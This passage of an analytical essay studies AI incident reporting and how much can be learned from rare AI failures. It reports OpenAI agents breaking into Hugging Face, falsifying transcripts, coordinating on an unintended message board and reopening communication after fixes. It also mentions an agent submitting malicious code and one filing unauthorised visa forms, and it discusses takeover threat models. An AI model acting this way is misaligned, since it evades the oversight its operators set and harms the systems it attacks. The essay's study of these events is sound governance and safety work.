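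The evidence was also in poor condition, unlike the evidence at the Iroquois Theatre, which John Freeman reached before anyone had moved the wreckage. OpenAI's repair in early July wiped the agents' first message board, and the transcripts did not record when each action took place. The agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, although METR found only small and obvious examples.

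The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. METR noticed no deliberate deception by its AI assistants but is not confident that it would have caught any. It did catch mistakes, including one assistant's failure to look at a large amount of data. This problem could get worse, because larger incidents will produce more records and investigators will need more help from AI to read them.

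The other inquiries were less independent. AISI first investigated its own test, and Anthropic its own model, although publishing separate analyses did expose a disagreement. METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse the training data. This would help them study why training had produced a model that behaved this way, which is the question the Hugging Face inquiries left most uncertain.

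### Who had to report

No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have escaped control, though general laws apply in some cases. Merken and Scarcella explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026) that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and that every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. If no such law applies, a company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public.

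Several newer rules deal specifically with AI.

| Rule | What it covers | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", narrowly defined | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours | Take effect at the start of 2027 |
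| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents" involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | In force; the EU is investigating OpenAI |
| Federal practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA | Loss of control over an agent, and near misses | Voluntary | Published in October 2026 |

California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold. SB 53's definition mostly requires a death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get past controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. The laws in New York and Illinois will make companies report sooner, but not much more. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no escape by an AI agent had yet clearly met the threshold.

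The EU's rules are somewhat broader but unclear. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one involving death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Hugging Face attack arguably caused none of these. The European Commission has said cybersecurity breaches count too, but its guidance is not binding. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The investigation may settle how much a company must disclose, and perhaps whether it must report such an incident at all.

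After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose unauthorised behaviour by agents immediately and called this "not optional" (Cross, 2026, *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*). In mid-October the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, then published voluntary practices.

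Those practices define a control incident as one in which an agent, without instructions, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The incident counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. An attack in which a person tricks the agent into misbehaving does not count, although it may be a cybersecurity incident. Under the practices, companies should also preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. OpenAI's decision to restart tests in July would probably not have met this last standard.

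The federal definition fits the events of 2026 much better than California's does. But California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its law, while the federal practices are voluntary. Congress has not passed any of the bills that would regulate frontier AI more strictly.

### GovAI's recommendations

Before these incidents, the Georgetown University think tank CSET had proposed a standardised national system for reporting AI incidents in the United States, drawing on other industries' reporting systems. In September 2026, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommended specific changes to the American state laws and the EU's rules. The table lists its seven recommendations beside events from 2026 that show why each might help.

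| Recommendation | Relevant event |
|---|---|
| Require companies to report near misses | A maintainer stopped the malicious code in AISI's test before it did any harm |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | An internal model drove the attack on Hugging Face |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI set the scope of METR's inquiry |
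| Make it easier to tell whose agent was responsible | Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | OpenAI's repair erased the first message board |
| Try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly | OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia about the Medicare breach |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | OpenAI's agents were communicating again within days of the first repair |

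Near-miss reporting would probably make the largest difference. If a company has to report only deaths, injuries and similar disasters, regulators will learn least about the failures they could learn from without anyone being hurt. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) includes near misses by defining an incident as an event that caused or could have caused harm. Near-miss reports could also help regulators estimate how likely a worse failure is.

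Comparing reports can reveal a pattern that a laboratory might have treated as an oddity if it had seen only one case. Impossible tasks played a part in the Hugging Face attack and the Trajectory Labs test, and AISI's agents sometimes wrongly believed that their task was impossible. Together, the three cases make it fairly clear that evaluators should check whether a task is solvable and give agents an acceptable way to stop.

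Independent investigation is the most expensive of the recommendations, and GovAI would reserve it for sufficiently serious events. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the EU, but the EU's reporting rules do not require an outside investigation or require the company to share what it learns with other developers. An outside investigator could look for management failures, which companies have the least incentive to describe.

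### Arguments against wider reporting

Lawyers may advise companies to say as little as possible. As Hoefer points out, a the same candid report that helps engineers learn what failed can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor learn what the company knew and when. It is unclear how much legal danger companies face. The main American computer-crime law requires proof that the attacker acted intentionally, so Fischer and Presta think companies mostly bear no responsibility when agents break into systems on their own. Merken and Scarcella note that prosecutors could still argue that a company recklessly allowed the misconduct.

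Aviation reduced this problem without giving airlines general immunity. American law keeps the NTSB's conclusions about an accident out of lawsuits for damages, though victims can still sue and use other evidence. Pilots can also report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. GovAI's proposed protections could similarly cover honest reports without excusing the conduct they describe. If the protections went further, companies might treat reporting as a way to avoid paying for harm, another form of moral hazard.

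Companies have a good reason not to publish everything, because a detailed account of how an agent broke into a company could help somebody else do the same. OpenAI told the maker of the affected software about a flaw its agents had used. Before publishing, AISI worked with the software platform GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind. Companies could send a full report to a government agency and publish a shorter one after the flaws are fixed.

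Some AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities with one another. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), it is unclear how they use the agreement in practice. Trade secrets are a weaker reason for secrecy than security is. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI removed from METR's report some context about how its research model was trained. Outsiders would need this kind of information to judge why the model misbehaved.

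Regulators could also receive far too many reports. If one in a thousand of the transcripts that Anthropic searched had contained a reportable near miss, that search would have produced about 141 reports. The federal practices define a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, which could cover a great deal. Regulators can't yet rank AI incidents by calculated risk, as nuclear regulators do with faults. METR's approach, in which companies would track all their incidents and investigate only the worst in depth, seems sensible, though whoever chose the worst ones would sometimes choose badly.

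A reporting system built around frontier developers will also miss many failures. SB 53's requirements to publish risk assessments apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but Trajectory Labs caused trouble with a frontier model it did not own. Matias and Zhang (2026) make a similar criticism of New York's law in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, because the law identifies frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them. They would pay more attention to how independently an AI system acts, where people use it and which tools it has.

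Open models are an even harder case, because once people have downloaded a model, its developer usually can't see what they do with it. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that open models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads between devices. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover everyone who builds, adapts or deploys such systems, and they want to make reporting easier. This would produce more reports. Many small operators have no security team to notice an incident, but the victims may notice it. Hugging Face, for example, detected the attack on its servers before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. A reporting system for open models should therefore probably accept reports from anyone.

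## What can be inferred from few failures or none

Better reporting would give regulators more AI failures to study, but the most serious kinds would still be rare, and some have never happened. Some people may find it reassuring that AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, while others may reply that nobody would have survived the worst kind to record it. Fairly simple mathematics is enough to work out how much can be concluded from either point.

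### A clean record

Suppose a system has the same small chance p of failing in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never fails is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn). To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians look for the value of p that would make such a record only 5% likely:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

This is the "rule of three". *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes it as very accurate when n is large. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urges surgeons to remember it when they read about an operation with no complications. If a surgeon has operated on 100 patients without a death, the true death rate could still be as high as 3%.

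To show that an AI system causes a given kind of disaster less than once in 10,000 years of operation, a developer would need about 30,000 system-years without one. If one disaster happened in that time, the upper bound on the yearly rate would rise from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of system-years observed, and the developer would need about 47,000 system-years in all.

The bound is deliberately pessimistic and should not be used as a best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism, so a regulator who added up the bounds for ten separate hazards would probably get a total that is far too high. A best guess should also draw on other knowledge. If 100 lorries have crossed a new bridge safely, the bound on the chance of it failing under the next one is 3%, but what engineers know about bridges justifies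 a lower estimate.

We have much less knowledge of that kind about AI, and the record is short. People have used general-purpose chatbots widely for about four years. If we treat each year as one trial, four years without a catastrophe rule out only annual risks above 53%. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because the rule of three is too rough for so few trials.) Hardly anyone thinks the risk has been that high, so the clean record does little to settle the disagreement about how high it is.

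### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. Aviation rules allowed fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over thirty years. The rules did not apply the figure to software faults, because no available method could show that software met it.

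Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explained why testing could not fill the gap. If a tester starts with no idea how often a program fails, and it then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, the answer is one half. A thousand hours without a failure therefore give the tester only even odds of another thousand without one. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the test would have to run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. A tester with good reason to trust the program beforehand can claim more, but then most of the confidence comes from that earlier trust and very little from the test.

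Finding and fixing faults makes software more reliable, but the gains shrink as the work goes on. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time to the next failure rose about 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing grew nearly twelvefold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up and get fixed first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and eventually the next repair may be as likely to make the program worse as to improve it.

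Learning from accidents is likely to have the same weakness with AI. It will work fairly well for failures that happen every week, but it may reveal almost nothing about a fault that has not yet caused a failure.

A developer's past successes do not solve the problem either. If a method has worked in all n of its previous projects and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will work next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the chance of failure is still 1/12, or about 8%. This estimate also assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that nobody had a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software were.

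Computers have since made testing much cheaper. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that engineers could now simulate very long tests, but thought that other doubts became more important as a result, such as whether the simulation was trustworthy. They also complained of being credited with a fixed numerical limit on what anyone could prove. They had never proposed one, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

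One sensible response is to avoid relying on near-perfect software. When the 1993 paper appeared, designers following British nuclear guidelines could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. The rest of the plant had to be safe enough to tolerate that failure rate.

### How many lessons arrive in time

Let q be the share of serious AI failures that are irretrievable. If every serious failure has the same chance q of being irretrievable, independently of the others, the chance of surviving the first k is

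(1 − q)ᵏ,

and the average number of survivable failures before the first irretrievable one is

(1 − q)/q.

| Share of serious failures that are irretrievable (q) | Average number of lessons first | Chance of at least 5 lessons | Chance of at least 20 lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 95% | 82% |
| 5% | 19 | 77% | 36% |
| 10% | 9 | 59% | 12% |

A society could plausibly need twenty lessons. Crawford's incomplete list of great city fires has more than two dozen entries, and cities were still burning down at the end of the period it covers. A society that needs twenty lessons will probably get them if 1% of serious AI failures are unrecoverable, but probably won't if 10% are.

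The table shows only the number of failures, and people do not always learn from a failure. Suppose there are twenty dangerous flaws, each of which keeps causing serious failures until somebody fixes it. If every fix works the first time, the chance of fixing all twenty before an irretrievable failure is 82% when q is 1% and 12% when q is 10%. If each attempted fix works only half the time, those chances fall to 67% and 2%. OpenAI's first repair in July 2026 was an attempted fix that did not work.

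If developers halve the number of serious failures per year and q stays the same, then on average the first irretrievable failure will take twice as long to arrive, but society will have no more serious failures to learn from before it does. The extra time is valuable only if people use it to learn from other sources, such as research, tests or less serious failures.

A constant q is also doubtful. A weak model can fail embarrassingly without being able to do anything irretrievable, but a much more capable one might do irretrievable harm. Suppose q starts at 1% and doubles after every five serious failures as models improve. The chance of getting twenty lessons is then 46%, and the chance of getting thirty is less than 3%, compared with 74% if q stayed at 1%. A society that had come through its first twenty failures might feel experienced, but the next failure would have a 16% chance of being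 irretrievable.

q could fall, as Leike might object, because developers improve their safeguards along with their models. But it would take a long record to tell whether q was rising or falling. Even if q were constant, twenty survivable failures in a row would rule out only values above about 14%, at 95% confidence. If q were 14%, the chance of surviving another twenty failures would be just 5%.

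### Where the formulas break down

A million copies of an AI model would accumulate thirty thousand system-years in eleven days, but the copies are identical, so they share any flaw the model has. Suppose the model behaves well until somebody publishes a new way around its safeguards, which then spreads to users everywhere. Running a million copies for eleven days beforehand provides only eleven days of evidence about whether this will happen. Insurers face a similar problem when one model causes a thousand claims.

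Evidence of reliability may also have to be collected again for each new model. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a prediction works only if future use resembles the test conditions, and that a program's reliability can vary greatly from one user to another. Frontier developers change their models every few months, and customers keep connecting them to new tools. Some of the old evidence surely still applies, but nobody knows how much.

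Counting failures can also mislead when a few of them do most of the damage. Suppose 99% of AI failures cost $1 million and 1% cost $1 billion, so that the average cost is about $11 million. There is an 82% chance that the first twenty failures someone sees will all cost $1 million each. That person would then estimate the average at $1 million, about one-eleventh of the true figure, and would have no evidence in the record that the estimate was too low.

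This pattern occurs in nuclear power. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) reports 74 precursors at American plants between 2015 and 2024. Two of them account for about 65% of the risk from all 74.

### What survivors can observe

The pessimist's argument from the start of this section is called the "anthropic shadow". Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people underestimate the frequency of disasters that could have prevented them from existing. The paper is mainly about natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

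In their example, there is a 50% chance of an enormous volcanic eruption in some period of the past, and humans would have only a 10% chance of surviving it. We know that humans survived. Given that, the chance that the eruption happened is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11, or about 9%.

The true chance of an eruption was 5.5 times as high as an estimate based on the survivors' history. The more lethal the disaster, the larger this gap. If an event would certainly have killed everyone, every surviving historian will find that it never happened, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates of its probability based on history.

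The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion probably doesn't follow. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, points out that survivors have two pieces of evidence. One is the number of eruptions in the geological record, which tends to understate the risk because a history with many eruptions would probably have left no survivors. The other is how long life has lasted, which suggests that eruptions are rare. In Thomas's model the two effects cancel out, and over a long history the observed frequency is a good guide to the true one.

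Thomas imagines a Martian whose existence never depended on Earth's volcanoes. The Martian reads Earth's geological record and estimates the risk from eruptions in the ordinary way. A human who reads the same record has essentially the same evidence, so it is hard to see why the human's estimate should differ. The human could not have observed an eruption that wiped out humanity, but this does not change what the evidence supports.

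*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, a forum post, applies similar reasoning to the Cold War. Suppose we start out thinking that the Cold War was equally likely to have carried a 99% or a 10% risk of human extinction. Humans would have had a 1% chance of surviving in the first case and a 90% chance in the second, so their survival favours the lower risk by 90 to 1. The post gets this answer under both of the main theories of how people should reason from their own existence.

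I think these critics are right on this point, and that surviving AI failures is therefore evidence that q is low. Twenty survivable failures in a row are about seven times as likely if q is 1% as they are if q is 10%. Pessimists cannot simply dismiss such a record, although it would be a poor guide to later failures if q were rising.

The critics' argument concerns how often fatal events happen and does not help anyone find out how they happen. Freeman could walk through the Iroquois Theatre and see that the vents were blocked, but nobody will inspect the wreckage of an irretrievable failure. Survivors may reasonably conclude that such failures are rare and still not know which precautions would prevent one.

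### What near misses add

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates the risk of meltdowns even though few have happened. In 1978 a review committee recommended that the NRC make more use of operating experience, and the NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Plants must report certain events, and reviewers discard about 85% of the reports at the first stage. Of the 165 reports in 2024, analysts examined 24 more closely. The programme identified ten precursors, one of which did not come from a plant's report.

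When an event such as a power cut disrupts a plant, analysts take the event as given and calculate the chance that it would have led to core damage, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). For broken equipment, they instead calculate the increase in risk.

On 24 July 2024, a reactor at the South Texas Project lost grid power. The reactor shut down automatically, the emergency diesel generators and cooling pumps started, and the core was not damaged. An analyst can estimate how close the plant came to core damage by drawing an event tree, which starts with the loss of power and branches wherever a safeguard might work or fail. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that sequence. The tree below is much simpler than the NRC's model, and its probabilities are illustrative.

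| After the plant loses grid power | Calculation | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| At least one diesel generator works | Treated as safe | 0 |
| All the generators fail and a steam-driven pump works, but the crew restore power too late | 0.0001 × 0.95 × 0.03 | 2.85 in a million |
| All the generators and the steam-driven pump fail, and the crew restore power too late | 0.0001 × 0.05 × 0.25 | 1.25 in a million |
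| Total | | 4.1 in a million |

The NRC estimated the chance of core damage in the South Texas event at 4 in a million. Demonstrating a chance that low with the rule of three would require about 750,000 losses of power at plants without any core damage. With an event tree, engineers can instead study the parts separately. A pump that fails 5% of the time, for example, would probably fail several times in a hundred tests.

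Near misses then show where the tree is wrong. Suppose inspectors found after a harmless power cut that a maintenance error had made the generators ten times as likely to fail together. The first number in each calculation would rise from 0.0001 to 0.001, and the total estimated risk from 4 in a million to 41 in a million. Engineers would also know what to repair.

Near misses can also show how quickly events become rarer as they become more severe. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that the programme evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005. Of these, 166 carried a chance of core damage above one in 10,000, 26 above one in 1,000, five above one in 100, and three above one in ten. Corcoran's rule of thumb is that events become ten times rarer with each step up in severity. Using it to extrapolate from the milder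 events would have predicted too few of the worst ones.

For some AI incidents, an investigator could draw a rough event tree today. After an agent in AISI's test submitted malicious code to a real project, the branches would be whether a maintainer accepted the code, whether anyone installed it before somebody noticed, and whether it then did serious damage. Researchers could estimate the probability of acceptance by studying how often maintainers approve disguised malicious code.

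Nobody knows all the branches for loss of control over a superintelligence. Nuclear engineers also missed some branches, including the possibility that operators would misread a stuck valve, but they could at least list a plant's pipes and pumps. AI agents pose a further difficulty because, unlike a broken generator, they can look for another way to reach a goal. When OpenAI closed one route its agents used to communicate, the agents found another within days, so the probability on one branch depended on what engineers had done to the others.

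### Learning from a single event

An organisation may have only one serious accident to learn from, or none. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organisations use such rare events to interpret history. One approach is to study a single event in much more detail, including what people noticed, what they decided and how their explanations changed afterwards. Another is to study events that nearly happened or might have happened. METR's investigators took the first approach when they used AI to read roughly 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, and AISI took the second when it recreated its own test and varied the conditions.

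The 1,300 transcripts are very good evidence of what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, but much weaker evidence of how often agents in general would do the same. However detailed they are, they record only one accident, and they came from one company, a few closely related models and one badly designed test.

March and colleagues also point out that an organisation needs its members to agree on what an event meant and to be correct about it. People can agree on a wrong explanation and act on it together, while a correct explanation may change nothing if nobody else accepts it. Near misses are particularly easy to interpret in two ways. If two aircraft almost collide and one pilot turns away in time, the event can be evidence that the skies are dangerous or that pilots know how to avoid collisions.

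AI incidents already produce this kind of disagreement. One person may see the open-source maintainer's rejection of the malicious code as proof that ordinary safeguards work, while another may see a model that attacked a real project and failed only because one person was paying attention. Both descriptions are accurate, but we cannot learn from one event how often other maintainers would be as careful. We could learn that from more cases, which is a further reason to collect near misses from many organisations.

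### How fast to adopt a technology while learning about it

To learn from using a technology, people have to use it before they know how harmful it is. Economists have tried to calculate how quickly people should adopt such a technology, and two well-known models lead to almost opposite recommendations.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a technology that raises productivity in many industries but might be dangerous, with society learning about the danger over time. They find that adoption should be gradual, typically starting slowly and speeding up later. If the possible harm is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because faster improvement also raises the damage it could do and so gives society more reason to learn about the danger before depending on the technology.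 Companies left to themselves will not choose the right pace if other people bear some of the harm.

Gans (2024) argues that whether to delay adoption depends on how regulators learn. If they discover harms mainly by watching people use AI, faster adoption lets them find and respond to those harms sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if people can later stop using the technology. In Acemoglu and Lensman's main model, by contrast, society learns as time passes, even if it delays adoption.

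Suppose a technology would bring a country $1 billion of benefits a year if everyone used it, and there is a 50% chance that it would also do $3 billion of harm a year. The benefits and any harm are proportional to the number of users. Adopting it everywhere at once would lose the country $500 million a year on average.

The country should wait if researchers will find out within a year, even if nobody uses the technology, whether it is harmful. But if people can find out only by using it, waiting achieves nothing, and a one-year trial with 10% of the population is clearly worth it. The trial would lose $50 million on average, but would give the country an even chance of gaining $1 billion in every later year. It would be worth it even if the people in the trial could never give the technology up, because they would lose $200 million a year in the bad case and the country would gain $1 billion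 a year in the good one.

The result changes if the harm does not shrink with the size of the trial. A single copy of a sufficiently dangerous AI system might cause an irreversible failure. If even a small trial could do that, the possible loss could exceed everything the technology would ever earn, and there would be no later years in which to apply the lesson.

Delay also does harm. Gans cites research finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability, and some of the lost inventions would presumably have helped patients. For hazards such as bad medical advice or mistaken visa applications, I think Gans has the better model, because limiting a release limits the harm and developers have learned a good deal from real use. For loss of control, neither waiting nor using the most capable systems is an attractive way to learn. Waiting helps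 only if researchers make progress in the meantime, and much of what they could study would be the failures of weaker systems.

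## Whether small failures teach enough to prevent fatal ones

If researchers mostly learn from failures they survive, they need to learn enough from those failures to prevent fatal ones. Yudkowsky thinks AI researchers won't. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* he compares superintelligence to a space probe, which engineers can test for years on Earth but cannot repair in person after launch. His critics, some of whom also consider AI very dangerous, think researchers can learn much more from working on weaker systems than he allows.

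### A single attempt with many parts

NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade seriously. Its designers had planned for problems like this by letting the lander accept new software by radio. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to stop the battery from discharging too far, and it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then receive no more updates, including any that might have restored that software. Engineers tried to work out where the antenna was pointing, but they never regained contact.

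The radio link let NASA correct many faults, but not a fault in the link itself. The AI equivalent of the link is people's ability to retrain a system or switch it off. If a superintelligence could resist both, people could not correct anything else about it. Yudkowsky therefore does not accept that a plan to fix problems later gives developers a second attempt.

One reader of the essay pointed out that the Viking engineers were short of time, because a battery of that type would not have recovered from running completely flat. Another objected that the fatal mistake was an error in software written on Earth, which more careful checking could have caught. That makes Viking a poor example of a fault nobody could have found in advance, though it still shows how people can lose their means of recovery.

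Mars Observer is a better example of a hidden fault. NASA lost contact with it in 1993, eleven months into its flight and three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had slowly leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes and exploded when the probe readied its engine. Engineers could not reproduce eleven months of weightlessness on the ground, even in a vacuum chamber.

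Yudkowsky distinguishes between retrying part of a project and retrying the whole project. A new company can redesign its athletic shoe many times, but it usually gets only one chance to succeed as a company, because the money runs out. France could lose a skirmish in 1940 without losing the war, but after the Germans took Paris, it could not go back to 1929 and redesign the Maginot Line, its chain of border forts. He argues that developers can likewise retrain a chatbot that gives bad advice and still have only one chance with the first AI able to kill everyone. He accepts that such an AI could also fail in milder ways, but a severe enough failure would leave nobody to try again.

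Readers also corrected the military history. Citing historians, one explained that France built the Maginot Line to push a German attack into Belgium, where the French army could meet it, and that this part of the plan worked. France fell because its army lost the battle. Yudkowsky can still cite the case as an example of a fatal untested assumption, because the Germans also came through the Ardennes, a forest that French commanders had expected to slow them down. Another reader raised a more damaging objection, which is that Germany also had only one attempt and succeeded. Having only one attempt does not make failure likely unless the task is also hard or the preparation poor.

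Yudkowsky thinks that superintelligence is a hard problem and that preparation for it is bound to be poor. Developers can safely learn only from AIs too weak to kill everyone, and a weak AI that reasons correctly will know that it is weak. Lending someone ten dollars does not show whether they would steal a billion, because a thief can work out which sum is worth stealing. He also thinks the change from a weak AI to a superintelligence is far greater than that from a NASA test chamber to space.

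AI developers also understand their systems much less well than NASA understood its probes. Yudkowsky compares them to medieval alchemists, who had many recipes that worked but did not understand why. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, he points out that a good solution can be simple and still take a long time to find. For decades, researchers built most neural networks with a fragile mathematical function called a sigmoid. They later found that a much simpler function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, worked far better. Yudkowsky expects developers to build the first superintelligence with similarly fragile methods, before they find the simple ones that work better.

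He concludes that nobody should try to build it with anything like present methods. He complains that critics often attribute to him two claims he does not make: that people can learn nothing from weak AIs, and that mathematicians could prove a superintelligence safe in advance.

### Whether a first critical try has to happen

People in this debate call the decisive moment the "first critical try". In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo explains that a try is critical if failure would be unacceptable, and first if all earlier tries differed from it in ways that matter. Being first is a matter of degree. The first launch of a rocket into orbit is very much a first try, while the eleventh flight of an identical capsule to the space station, with new astronauts, hardly is.

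The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that critical tries, where failure would rule out another attempt, can be quite safe. If a new bottle of water contained a deadly poison, whoever drank from it could not learn from the mistake, but people drink bottled water without worrying because it almost certainly isn't poisoned. There is never a second attempt after an existential catastrophe, so the important question is how likely the first attempt is to fail.

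Carlsmith also asks whether AI must lead to a critical try at all. He ties the idea to a "decisive strategic advantage", which AIs have if an attempt by them to kill or disempower all humans would succeed. Until AIs have this advantage, any takeover attempt would fail. Afterwards, people's safety depends on what the AIs choose to do. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of advantage.

| Kind of advantage | What it means | Could people prevent it? |
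|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over without help from other AIs | Plausibly, and Carlsmith thinks they should try |
| Coordination | A group of agents could take over together and are able to coordinate | Harder, because people may need some AIs to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Humans would lose control if a set of agents all sought power within a short period, even without coordinating | Harder still, because stopping agents from communicating would not be enough |
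| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a long period | Easier than over a short period, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

To prevent a unilateral advantage, people would have to keep power widely spread and keep improving their defences, so that no single AI could defeat everyone else. This would be hard if one AI improved itself very quickly. It might also require using other powerful AIs as guards, which could then join a takeover. Carlsmith suggests limiting the ability of AIs to coordinate, but this has already proved difficult. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 organised themselves on a message board that nobody had meant to give them.

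Even if a critical try happens, people can prepare for it. Carlsmith's example is the Moon landing, which succeeded the first time because NASA had learned enough in similar but safer conditions. Two months before Apollo 11, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. That rehearsal was useful because the Moon's gravity would be the same during the actual landing. A rehearsal with an AI is less reliable if the model can distinguish it from real use, and recent models often can.

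Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that an AI that wanted to take over might face a first critical try of its own. It might fail, and Carlsmith counts catching an AI in the attempt as one way people could learn. But the AI is in a better position than we are, because it can try something else if a failed attempt goes unnoticed or can't be traced. An attempt could also kill everyone and leave the AI unable to survive without us, a risk that only the AI would have chosen.

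### Trial and error before the critical point

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he complains that Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that people can't learn anything about alignment beforehand. Christiano thinks researchers can learn a lot by building simple models that fail in the ways they fear and seeing which remedies work. He thinks they can also study deception in advance. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI's deception could conceal other problems until it was too late. Christiano replies that if researchers solve deception, they can then study those other problems, and if they don't, they will have failed anyway.

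Christiano also doubts that developers will face a single leap from weak AI to superintelligence. They can keep training their systems as capabilities gradually increase, and each system can help with the next. He expects that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it will also greatly speed up alignment research. This depends on having enough time between systems, and Christiano may have become less confident about that. According to a commenter on *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026*, he now gives a 40% chance to a "slow" takeoff, in which the world economy would double over four years before it first doubled in one.

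Christiano is more pessimistic about whether people will use what they could learn. Engineers often settle their disagreements when something visibly breaks. But a company can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force it to solve the problem in time. Christiano thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one much less. The history of fire suggests this concession is serious. Fire chiefs proposed a standard hose coupling thirty years before Baltimore burned, and the delay in adopting one had little to do with science.

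Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, wrote in reply to Yudkowsky's 2026 essay that there is some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of AI capability, and that work with weaker AIs can substantially reduce that chance. Researchers can use those AIs to test alignment and control methods and to do safety research. People can also make society harder to attack in the meantime. How much this helps depends on how long people have, how well they use the time, and how closely the weaker AIs resemble the stronger ones. Marks thinks the process ends either in catastrophe or when people can hand over to AIs that will manage the rest properly.

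If p₁, p₂ and so on are the risks at successive levels, the chance of surviving n levels is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

If each level carries a 10% risk of a fatal failure, the chance of avoiding one is 35% over ten levels and 12% over twenty. If the lessons from each level halve the risk at the next, the chance is 81% over ten levels and hardly falls after that. Marks's hope therefore depends on people learning fast enough to keep reducing the risk as AIs become more capable.

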